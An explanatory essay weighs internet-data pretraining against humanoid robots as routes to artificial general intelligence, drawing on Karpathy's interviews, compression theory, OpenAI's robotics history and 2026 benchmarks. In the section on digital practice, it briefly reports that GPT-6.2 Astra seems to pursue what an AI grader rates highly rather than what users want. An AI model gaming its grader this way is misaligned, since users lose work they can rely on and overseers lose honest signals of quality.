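# Humanoid robots or internet data: two routes to artificial general intelligence compared

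## The two routes and what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most kinds of work. Researchers define it differently and still disagree over whether physical work counts. They also disagree about how to build it. Some expect it to come from text, images and video posted online, and others from robots that live and work among people.

On the internet route, developers start with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of existing data. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a document, adjusts when the prediction is wrong, and repeats this across much of the internet. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. The tasks are digital, such as writing a program that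 passes its tests, and don't involve a robot.

On the robot route, developers build humanoid robots (machines shaped roughly like a person, with arms, hands and usually legs), place them in homes and workplaces, and train on what the robots experience there. The case for this route rests on embodiment, which means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. Robots are expensive, break, and gather experience only in real time, so supporters usually concede that this route is slower but argue that it is more certain to work. Others take a position between the two routes, that video, simulation and digital practice can supply most of what a body would, without a humanoid.

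### Karpathy on bodies and AGI

Andrej Karpathy has worked on both routes. He was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and later directed AI at Tesla, the carmaker that is developing a humanoid called Optimus. He discussed both kinds of work in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy* (29 October 2022). He said that large neural networks that have to predict the next word across a massive internet data set "take on pretty surprising magical properties".

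Karpathy did not think text was necessarily enough. According to an automatic summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode by the site Summify, he held that fully understanding the world would also require images, video and audio, and potentially a body that interacts with the physical world. He favoured the humanoid shape because people have built the world around their own bodies, so a machine of that shape could serve as a general interface to it, using the same doors, stairs and tools. Optimus is, in the summariser's words, a very hard project and a promising platform for AGI. That claim is easy to overstate, and the show's own clips channel gave an excerpt the much stronger title "Tesla Bot will lead to AGI".

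Gizmodo's *Optimus may be the key to human-level artificial intelligence* paraphrases Karpathy as saying that Optimus has an advantage over a program like ChatGPT because it moves around in the real world and has access to the internet. ChatGPT came out a month after the Fridman interview, so if Gizmodo was drawing on that interview, it added the comparison with ChatGPT itself. A robot of that kind has both internet data and a body, so the comparison is less even than the phrase "two routes" suggests.

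Doubts about data without a body go back a decade further. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) discussed a photograph of Barack Obama pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to recognize that some of the people are mirror reflections and infer from the man's stance that he is on a scale, which is only a few white pixels against a pale background. The viewer also has to know that pressing on a scale raises the reading, that the man cannot see the foot behind him, that people worry about their weight, and that the onlookers are laughing because he is about to be confused. Standard tests at the time required programs to do little more than label each image or draw a box around each object.

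Karpathy could not see where a computer would get all this knowledge, or how anyone would even collect data that shows it how a scale works. He rejected the idea that more images, video and text, with a better learning algorithm, would be enough. "A seemingly inescapable conclusion for me is that we may also need embodiment", he wrote. He was asking for years of continuous, structured experience, the ability to interact with the world, and a learning method that he could barely imagine. These can come separately. A camera on someone's head records continuous experience without letting a system act, and a simulated body can act without a physical robot. The essay's argument has limited weight today because it rests on Karpathy not seeing another way, and he wrote it before anyone had trained a network on a large part of the internet.

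The scale illustrates grounding, a link between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, through perception, action or other feedback. A program might write faultless sentences about scales even though nothing connects the word to an object that gives slightly when someone steps on it. The symbol grounding problem is whether words alone could ever supply that connection. Philosophers were debating it long before language models existed.

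In October 2025 Karpathy put it differently, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI developers are building "ghosts or spirits or whatever people want to call it", not animals. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution built the ability in. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have written online, which produces fully digital entities that mimic humans. He called this pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give reinforcement learning a workable starting point.

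Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge, since three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining provides both, because the model picks up facts and also develops internal circuits that let it learn from whatever input it is given. The facts are kept only in compressed form. By Patel's figures, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and can store about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what remains a hazy recollection. He suspects that models rely on it too much, and he thinks AI agents do poorly on tasks that go beyond what exists on the internet. Working in a stranger's kitchen might well be such a task.

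The remark about ghosts bears on one argument for robots, that machines must learn with a body because every intelligent creature we know of did. The argument is much weaker if pretraining leads to a different kind of intelligence from a different starting point. A body could still be useful, and Karpathy told Patel that developers should make these systems more animal-like over time.

He also drew a lesson about the order of training from his early years at OpenAI, where one of his projects tried to use reinforcement learning to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. With no prior training, the agent pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. He said today's computer-using agents work better because their developers start with a language model. If the same holds for robots, the robot route should also start with internet data.

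In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, from early 2026, Karpathy said he expected the physical world to lag well behind the digital one. "Atoms are a million times harder", he said, drawing on his years in self-driving cars. Yet he also doubted how far an intelligence could get using only the information it already had, and thought it would eventually have to run experiments. His example was a company that automates materials science research, where laboratory equipment does the sensing and contact with the physical world doesn't require a humanoid robot.

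### Four questions

Karpathy's statements do not contradict one another as much as they may appear to, because they answer different questions. Arguments about robots and AGI often run four of them together:

- Is a body necessary for AGI?
- Is internet data sufficient for AGI?
- Which route is faster?
- Does a system that cannot do physical work count as AGI at all?

If internet data is sufficient for artificial general intelligence, a body is not necessary. Showing that internet data is insufficient would not prove that a body is necessary, however, because simulated worlds, laboratory instruments or long practice on digital jobs could supply what is missing.

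Suppose developers train a system on online text, pictures and plans, then let it practise with design software. Builders and clients rate its kitchen plans as highly as those of an experienced designer. But the system burns the food and drops the pan when someone connects it to a pair of robot arms and has it try to cook.

Internet data and digital practice were therefore enough for designing kitchens, without a body. Cooking is a less clear case. A system needs some kind of body to cook, but whether it needs one to *learn* to cook is a separate question. Dropped pans are poor evidence on that question if the robot's hands are at fault, which they may well be. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* argues that the humanoids now shipping are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects, and he points to the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control.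 A better test would be to give the system good hands and measure how much practice it needs. If it needed only an afternoon, that would suggest it had already learned most of cooking from the internet, whereas several years would suggest it had not.

In this example, the internet route has reached AGI first only if AGI requires just desk work, such as designing kitchens. If it also requires cooking, neither route has reached it. No experiment can settle which definition to use, but the choice can decide an argument without anyone noticing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted on 4 March 2026 that Tesla would be one of the companies to build AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form" (Ekpotu, 2026, *Elon Musk*). That prediction could still be correct if another company reached AGI first on a computer.

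The same example could also support the robot route. The plans might look excellent on paper but have an oven door that blocks the only path to the sink and store the heaviest pots above head height. If these faults persisted however many more plans and photographs the developers added, but disappeared after the system had spent some months working in kitchens through a robot, that would be evidence that a system can learn something through a body that internet data lacks. This would matter even to people who think AGI doesn't need to perform physical tasks.

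### What "more certain" has to mean

The claim that the robot route is slower but more certain can't be tested until "more certain" is defined. The useful definition is that the route has a higher chance of eventually producing AGI, whatever the date. The phrase could also mean that the arrival date is easier to predict or that a robot company is a safer investment, but neither of these is about whether AGI arrives.

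I(t) is the probability that the internet route has produced AGI by year t, and R(t) is the same probability for the robot route. "Slower" means that R(t) is below I(t) in the early years. "More certain" means that R(t) is eventually above I(t), so the two curves must cross. With invented numbers, the internet route might have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within fifteen years and a 60 per cent chance of ever succeeding, while the robot route might have a 20 per cent chance within fifteen years and an 80 per cent chance of ever succeeding. Someone who believed those figures could bet on the internet route for the next decade and still call the robot route more certain.

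On this reading, an internet-trained system that reached AGI without robots would refute the claim, because nothing can be more probable than an event that has already happened. A missed deadline for robots would not refute it. Unless such a system appears, the most informative evidence will be whether systems without bodies stop improving at some kinds of task no matter how much data they get, and whether robot experience then lets them improve further.

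The comparison also has to use the same definition of AGI for both routes. If AGI includes physical work, a route that never involves a robot cannot reach it, so the claim that the humanoid route is "more certain" is true by definition. If AGI covers only work at a computer, the claim could be false, and it is harder to defend.

If the robot builders may start from an internet-trained model, as Karpathy's lesson about order suggests they should, they have everything the internet route has. Ignoring cost, their probability of eventual success is the probability that the internet route succeeds alone, plus the probability that it fails and robot experience supplies what was missing. The robot route is therefore at least as likely to succeed. The dispute is over the size of the second probability, and over whether video or simulation could supply the same thing for less money. But cost also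 affects the odds, because a company that spends its money on motors and factories has less to spend on training. It could end up less likely to succeed than a rival that builds no robots.

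## The case for training on internet data first

Supporters of the internet route believe a system can learn a great deal about the world by predicting text. Their main theoretical argument comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, in which predicting data well and compressing it well are the same problem.

### Prediction as compression

Given the unfinished sentence "she let go of the glass and it ___", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program that uses those probabilities to store the sentence needs log2(1/p) bits for the next token, where a bit is a single 0 or 1 and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

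Suppose the next word is "fell". A model that hasn't learned what happens to a dropped glass might give that word a probability of 0.05, for a loss of log2(20), or 4.32 bits. A model that has learned that things fall might give it 0.8, for a loss of only 0.32 bits. Learning that things fall therefore reduces the loss by 4 bits here, and reduces it further wherever something else is dropped in the training data. Confidence in the wrong word increases the loss. If the story takes place on a space station and the glass "floated", a model that gave that word a probability of 0.001 would have a loss of almost 10 bits, more than a model that took the setting into account.

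Arithmetic coding is the standard way to compress text using a model's probabilities for each next symbol. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same way, and continues. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "AIXI". The letter A has a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I then has a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of all the symbols that occurred. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies this interval, and its length in bits is about the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of those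 probabilities. Anyone with the file and the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

Pretraining reduces the average of this same quantity, so training a model to predict the internet also trains it to compress the internet, even if nobody makes a compressed file. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who led its robotics team and later its language and code teams, described compression on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Wojciech Zaremba*) as learning a model of reality and then storing only the model's mistakes.

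Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how general this ability is. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, to compress small greyscale patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, without further training. The abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4 per cent of the original for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, while the results table gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed images more than PNG (58.5 per cent) and speech more than FLAC (30.3 per cent), formats designed for images and sound. A small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text well but roughly doubled the size of the images.

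Chinchilla had apparently learned to pick up new patterns from the data it was given. Each piece was only 2,048 bytes long, however, and a patch of 32 by 64 pixels rarely shows a whole object. The experiment is good evidence that training on varied text produces a general ability to find patterns, but not that the model could recognize what the photographs showed.

Those figures also leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and it compressed one gigabyte of data at a time, so counting the model makes the output about 140 times larger than the input. A model has to compress terabytes of data before the space saved exceeds its own size, and the internet supplies that much. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 has so little room for each token that storing rules that help with many sentences works better than storing the sentences themselves.

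There is also a mathematical ideal behind the argument. The Solomonoff predictor, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, averages the predictions of every possible program and gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2^−n. If S is this predictor, q is any rival program and L(q) is the rival's length in bits, then for any data x:

−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + L(q)

The left side is S's total prediction loss on the data, which exceeds the competing program's loss by at most that program's length. This limit doesn't grow with the amount of data, so with enough data S predicts almost as well as the best program, including one that simulates whatever produced the data.

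No computer can run the Solomonoff predictor, and nobody knows how closely a large neural network approaches it. The guarantee also applies only to predicting the data supplied. A model can save the same 4 bits on "fell" by learning some physics or by memorizing that sentences about dropped glasses tend to end that way. How much physics a model can learn from text is a separate dispute.

### Why start with digital data

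Compression may explain how internet data could be enough, but the case for using it *first* rests on four more practical premises.

The first argument is that the data already exists. People have been putting their writing, code and pictures online for decades, for their own reasons. Zaremba told Fridman that when his team began work on robots, there was "essentially no data" from the real world. He thought progress would be very easy with gigabytes of first-person recordings of robots solving varied problems. Programmers had already produced the equivalent data for programming by writing code.

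The second premise is that copies of a model are free, which is nearly true. Copying Chinchilla means copying 140 gigabytes, and the copy can do everything the original can, although running it still takes computer chips. A robot's software is just as easy to copy, but developers who want ten thousand robots to practise at once need ten thousand bodies. Zaremba complained that robots require maintenance and are hard to replicate a million times.

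Digital trials also run faster than real time, and developers can repeat them exactly. One attempt at writing a program can fail its tests in a second, and the next can begin from the same starting point. On Zaremba's team, one colleague's model kept beating everyone else's at the same robot task for no visible reason. He turned out to be running it from a laptop with a faster processor, so the robot reacted with less delay. Such causes are hard to find in physical trials because no two are the same. But not everything done at a computer gives quick feedback. A business plan, for example, can't succeed or fail until its customers decide whether to buy.

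The last premise is that a capable digital system can then help to solve robotics. It could write control software, design simulations and analyse failed trials. *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon's robotics researchers, describes extending coding agents to robots as the next step after digital work. It also notes that agents which write a robot's control program in a single pass often depend on perception and movement functions that people have prepared. There is some evidence that AI already speeds up technical research, at least on AI itself. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which tests AI models, investigated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate was uncertain,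 ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and the speed-up may not carry over fully to robotics, where hardware wears out.

These four premises support training on internet data first, and even someone who thinks AGI will eventually need a body can accept them. The last is the most doubtful. If robots can learn some things only from years of real contact with objects, a company that postpones robotics also postpones collecting that experience, and a clever digital system can't fully make up the lost time.

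### OpenAI's robotics decision

OpenAI tried starting with robots before it switched to training on internet data first. Its early robotics team taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube by itself. Zaremba told Fridman that the team chose the task because nobody could program the finger movements manually. Because the team had little real data, it trained the hand's neural network in simulation for thousands of simulated years, setting the cube's friction and weight at random each time. The network had a memory, so it learned to press harder when one side of a cube was stiff. Because it could handle the whole range of simulated cubes, it could also handle a real one.

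OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, as Zaremba revealed the following year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes an interview in which he said that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that the lack of it was holding robotics back. He still believed in the team's work, but said that some components were missing "from the perspective of AGI", because the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data that its own systems generated (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the company believed it could reach general intelligence faster without robots.

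Zaremba told Fridman that if he were starting a robotics company now, he would spend about 10 million dollars recording people as they steered robots, then train a model to imitate them. OpenAI later did something similar. It formed a new robotics team in 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), and opened a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. About 100 data collectors there guided robot arms through tasks such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI sessizce robot eğitimi gerçekleştiriyor*, which relays a report by Business Insider. The Decoder writes that the new team aims to build general-purpose robots that wouldDrive progress toward AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that the company will build a humanoid and hopes to show "a cool demo in 2027", though Engadget's *OpenAI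 is building a humanoid robot* reports that he considers the details of the body less important than the "brain".

In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved this team too, moving the researchers to its main research group and the hardware engineers to its product organisation. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that, according to the company, robotics remains part of its long-term strategy and the change should speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected progress to come from models like Sora, its video generator. They changed their minds when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, released that September, proved able to control robots directly.

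Early tests partly support them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated handling tasks. The best listed vision-language-action model, a type built to turn images and instructions into robot movements, succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks Astra above all 40 publicly listed robot controllers on another simulated test, RoboDojo, although Astra succeeded in only 22.48 per cent of 2,100 trials. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra's success rate was 83.5 per cent on one test that used simple grippers, but only 18.96 per cent on the one test that used dexterous hands, which humanoids will probably need to do people's jobs.

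People outside OpenAI were more cautious. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI now seems to treat robotics as one more application of general intelligence, according to Infobae's account of the report. He also said that language models are slow and run on distant servers, which leaves room for small specialised models on the robot itself. Russ Tedrake, who runs the company Walden Robotics, pointed out that robotics companies have machines working in real factories and the data that comes from them. OpenAI was also cutting costs at the time, so its reorganisation is weak evidence about the science. Its earlier decision to prioritise language models over its robotics team looks better in hindsight, because those models now control some simulated robots better than specialised systems do, though nobody can say what the Rubik's Cube team would have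 achieved with the same money.

### Practice on digital tasks

The leading models no longer learn only from internet data. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), without specifying how much each contributed. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model or another program. For example, a model might write a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checking program might keep the correct ones for later training.

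This training fills a gap that Zaremba had described in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which had learned from what people wrote and never from its own mistakes. If a user chatted with it as though it were Elon Musk and claimed to be married to him, the model would carry on as if that were true, but the real Musk would object. Children drop false beliefs quickly, Zaremba said, because they get feedback from the world. He thought programming could partly substitute for that feedback, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works, whereas judging a piece of writing takes a person.

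In reinforcement learning on digital tasks, the developer gives a model a job, such as fixing a software bug, and the tools to do it. The model reads files, makes changes, runs the tests and reads the error messages, and a grader scores the result. The model can find methods that nobody wrote down, rather than imitating a record of someone else's work. This training has improved agents that use a keyboard and mouse, which Karpathy's early project at OpenAI tried and failed to build. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs.

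This weakens the objection that internet models only absorb descriptions and never act, because a failed test is feedback from outside the text, and such feedback can ground words like "file" or "crash". It also weakens the strongest form of the internet argument, that compressing the internet is enough, because a model that becomes excellent only after millions of graded attempts cannot be evidence for that claim. The evidence now supports combining internet data with practice, and the two routes differ mainly over whether the practice has to be physical.

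Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. An automatic judge of essays or business advice is much easier to fool than a compiler or a proof checker, so digital practice works best on tasks where someone can write down what counts as success.

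### The limited supply of text

The stock of human writing is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the central estimate.

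A larger model cannot get around this limit indefinitely. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes and counted each network's size as part of the compressed file. For every data set there was a best size, beyond which extra parameters added more to the file than they saved through better compression. By this measure, a fixed amount of internet data justifies only a model of limited size. Developers care about what a model can do rather than the length of a file, so they do not have to count parameters this way, but the result shows why they want more data whenever they build a larger model.

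The usual reply is that models no longer learn only from text. Video and audio add a great deal, and practice generates new data for as long as there are tasks to attempt. The reply is strongest in mathematics and programming. A proof checker provides new information about whether each proof is valid, and there is no limit to the number of proofs it can check. A model that trains on its own unchecked essays gets no comparable information. The training may organise the model's existing knowledge more usefully, but it can't reveal how long a new kind of glue takes to set, because someone has to test the glue to find out.

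A shortage of text is therefore a reason to find new sources of data, and robots are only one of them. The shortage has not visibly stopped progress so far. The models of late 2026 came out during the period when Epoch AI expected the text to run out, and they do better than their predecessors on most tests.

### What leading models could do in 2026

METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were not hard enough. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving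 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), again reported rapid improvement that is becoming harder to measure.

Mathematics shows the steepest rise. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, according to a September 2026 article by QbitAI, and OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, between the two scores, and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the rise is far too large for the revision to explain. Still, each problem is fully stated and has an answer that a program can check, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what to try to prove. Astra also trails in software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's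 index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on the dispute about bodies. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it learns what to do, so memorised text is of limited help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The first run cost 26,000 dollars and the second 19,000.

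The lower figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The higher one better shows what Astra can do when it remembers its own reasoning, as a person playing the same games would. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. It was building a small world model, a description of how a scene will change after each action, through interaction without a body. The games are simple, however. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that closed puzzles in which the same action always has the same effect do not capture the real world's open-ended complexity, and that mastering them does not prove AGI.

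Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at Astra's release, saying he personally believes the company has reached AGI. But he left users to decide whether the model meets the definition.

The main reason to doubt him is that models can do well on benchmarks without being generally competent. Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour tasks that a program can grade, so models may be strongest on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI shows this happening. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's charts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that models could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October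 2026 than the popular forecasts predicted. Similarly, Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet struggle to work out what the user wanted.

Defenders of the internet route can answer that performance on real work is improving too, only more slowly, and Naam calls current abilities impressive. They can also cite METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate concerns the results of actual research, but citing it is partly circular because it relies on a capabilities index that combines benchmark scores. Naam's data is harder to dismiss, though it covers only two companies and a few months.

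These failures do not clearly favour the robot route either. The models struggle with vague instructions, shifting goals and work that nobody has divided into tasks that can be graded. People learn to handle these problems from clients and colleagues, often in desk jobs.

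## The case for humanoid robots that live among people

People start learning to cope with vague instructions and shifting goals long before they have a desk job. A child spends years grabbing, dropping and breaking things around adults who react, and supporters of humanoid robots think online data cannot replace what this teaches. They want a machine to learn in a similar way, in a body that fits human surroundings and among people who respond to what it does. Many add that each robot sold would supply more experience to learn from. Some also say that a system that can't do physical work wouldn't count as AGI.

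### Who is betting on bodies

China's government has made embodied AI a national priority. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the policy through official documents. In May 2023, the city of Beijing listed embodied intelligence among the new paths to general AI that it would support. That November, the industry ministry called for a humanoid "brain" built on large AI models. In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee chose it for accelerated development. The city of Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan (13.8 billion dollars).

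Leading Chinese scientists give AGI as a reason. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further and describes embodied intelligence as the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

This evidence of a bet on humanoids is weaker than it looks. The Chinese term for embodiment covers virtual agents as well as physical ones, and the ministry's humanoid brain starts from a large model, so the plan combines the two routes. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts embodied models as one of three paths to AGI, alongside brain emulation and models built on big data. A government would also have good industrial reasons to fund robots even if AGI never came. Hannas and colleagues themselves warn that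 the research may only produce better robots, because embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

In the United States, the best-known bet on humanoid robots is Elon Musk's. He predicted in a one-sentence post on X that Tesla would probably be the first company to make AGI in humanoid form. Qazinform's *Tesla to be among firms to develop AGI* (2026) reproduces the post from an Anadolu Agency report. The post gives no argument or date. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026), which is openly hostile to Musk, reports that in 2024 he expected AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. It also argues that Tesla's market value, roughly 1.5 trillion dollars at the time, depended on investors seeing it as an AI and robotics company. Musk's poor record and financial motive leave little reason to believe the prediction on his word, though they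 don't make it false.

Musk is betting on language models as well as robot experience. Electrek reports that his company xAI, which makes the language model Grok, has told investors it will build the AI for Optimus. In December 2026 Musk showed "Groktimus", a system that combines Grok with Tesla's driving and robot-vision technology to control a computer in real time. The system played a game in the demonstration. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes this as a way to show off general control technology for Optimus, and notes that foreign media wanted the technology verified.

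### Every agreed example has a body

The only examples of general intelligence that everyone accepts are living creatures, all of which have bodies. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) call people and animals "proofs by existence" that a body may be crucial. They treat intelligence broadly, as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, and see a continuum from octopuses and chimpanzees to people. They hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient.

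Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington who took part in the workshop, argues that the brain evolved together with the body and can learn about the world and change it only through the body. She therefore regards coordinating movement as the ultimate purpose of the nervous system.

An existence proof shows that something is possible, which is much less than showing that nothing else is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the gap clear. Let N be the hypothesis that general intelligence needs a body, and E the observation that every known example has one. The evidence multiplies the odds on N by

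P(E | N) / P(E | not N)

The fact that every known intelligence has a body barely changes the odds that intelligence requires one. If it did, every example would certainly have a body. But evolution works only on living things that feed and reproduce, and they need bodies for that, so every intelligence it produced would have a body even if intelligence itself didn't require one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. All the known examples are also made of living cells, and hardly anyone concludes that a robot needs cells to be intelligent.

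The examples do show that bodies and natural selection together produced general intelligence over hundreds of millions of years. A humanoid would learn mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Nobody knows whether having a body would help gradient descent as much as it helped natural selection. Fellous and colleagues also say that today's humanoids are very different from animals despite the resemblance. Animals have soft tissue, dense touch sensing in the skin and feedback at every level of the nervous system, whereas most robots are stiff machines with a single central controller.

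Supporters can reply that although robots copy only part of the one process known to have produced general intelligence, language models copy even less of it. This is a fair reason to take the robot route seriously, but not to call it more certain to succeed.

People whose bodies limit what they can do or sense offer a better test of how much of a body intelligence requires. Christy Brown, an Irish writer born with severe cerebral palsy, could reliably control little more than his left foot, and wrote with it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language from words spelled into her hand, and later earned a degree and wrote books. Brown had very little practice at handling objects, and Keller lacked sight, the sense that supplies robots with most of their data.

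Neither case shows that a mind can do without a body. Brown and Keller could both sense and act, and the people around them responded. They also inherited brains that evolved in able-bodied ancestors, so evolution may have supplied what practice did not. But an internet-trained model also benefits from other people's bodies, because people with bodies produced its training data. If inheritance can replace so much of an individual's own practice, the dispute is over whether text and video pass on enough of what people learned through their bodies.

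Even a proof that general intelligence requires a body wouldn't show that the body must be humanoid, or even physical. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated bodies as bodies, and Brunton's own group is building a model of the fruit fly's nervous system inside a simulated fly.

### Learning by acting

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), researchers at Huawei, argue in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* that language models learn which things occur together, whereas an agent that acts can learn what causes what.

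Suppose a system is trained on recordings of people opening 100 jars, of which 80 have loose lids and 20 have stuck ones. People run hot water over only the stuck lids. Loose lids open 95 per cent of the time, warmed or not. Stuck lids open 50 per cent of the time after warming, but would open only 10 per cent of the time without it. The recordings therefore show warmed jars opening less often than the others, 50 per cent of the time compared with 95. A system that learned only this correlation would wrongly predict that hot water makes jars harder to open.

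A robot that tossed a coin to decide which jars to warm would discover the opposite. Statisticians write do(warm) for warming a jar whatever the state of its lid, and the chances are then:

P(open | do(warm)) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86

P(open | do(not warm)) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

Hot water raises the chance of opening a jar by 8 percentage points. The robot can find this out without knowing which lids are stuck, because it tosses a coin to decide whether to use hot water, so the choice doesn't depend on the lid.

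Paolo and colleagues also cite an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten could move a carousel and another could only ride on it, so both saw the same things. Only the kitten that controlled the carousel developed normal vision. Both kittens had bodies, so the experiment is evidence for the value of control. A simulated agent that steers its own camera also has control. A humanoid under teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely to record its movements, is in this respect more like the second kitten. The experiment also tested only vision, which is far from general reasoning.

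Agents also learn affordances by acting. Affordances are the psychologist James Gibson's term for the uses that an object offers to a particular agent. For example, a jar can be opened only by someone with a strong enough grip. A robot has to learn some of its affordances from its own body. It is less clear why a system that designs kitchens would need a body, because it needs to know about the grip of the people who will cook there, and they can describe it.

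A model can learn the results of other people's actions from recorded data, because the internet is full of experiments, repair guides and complaints about what happened when somebody tried something. Models also learn from their own actions when they practise digital tasks, for example by changing a program and observing the effects. Paolo and colleagues described language models as static in 2024, when that description was more accurate than it is now.

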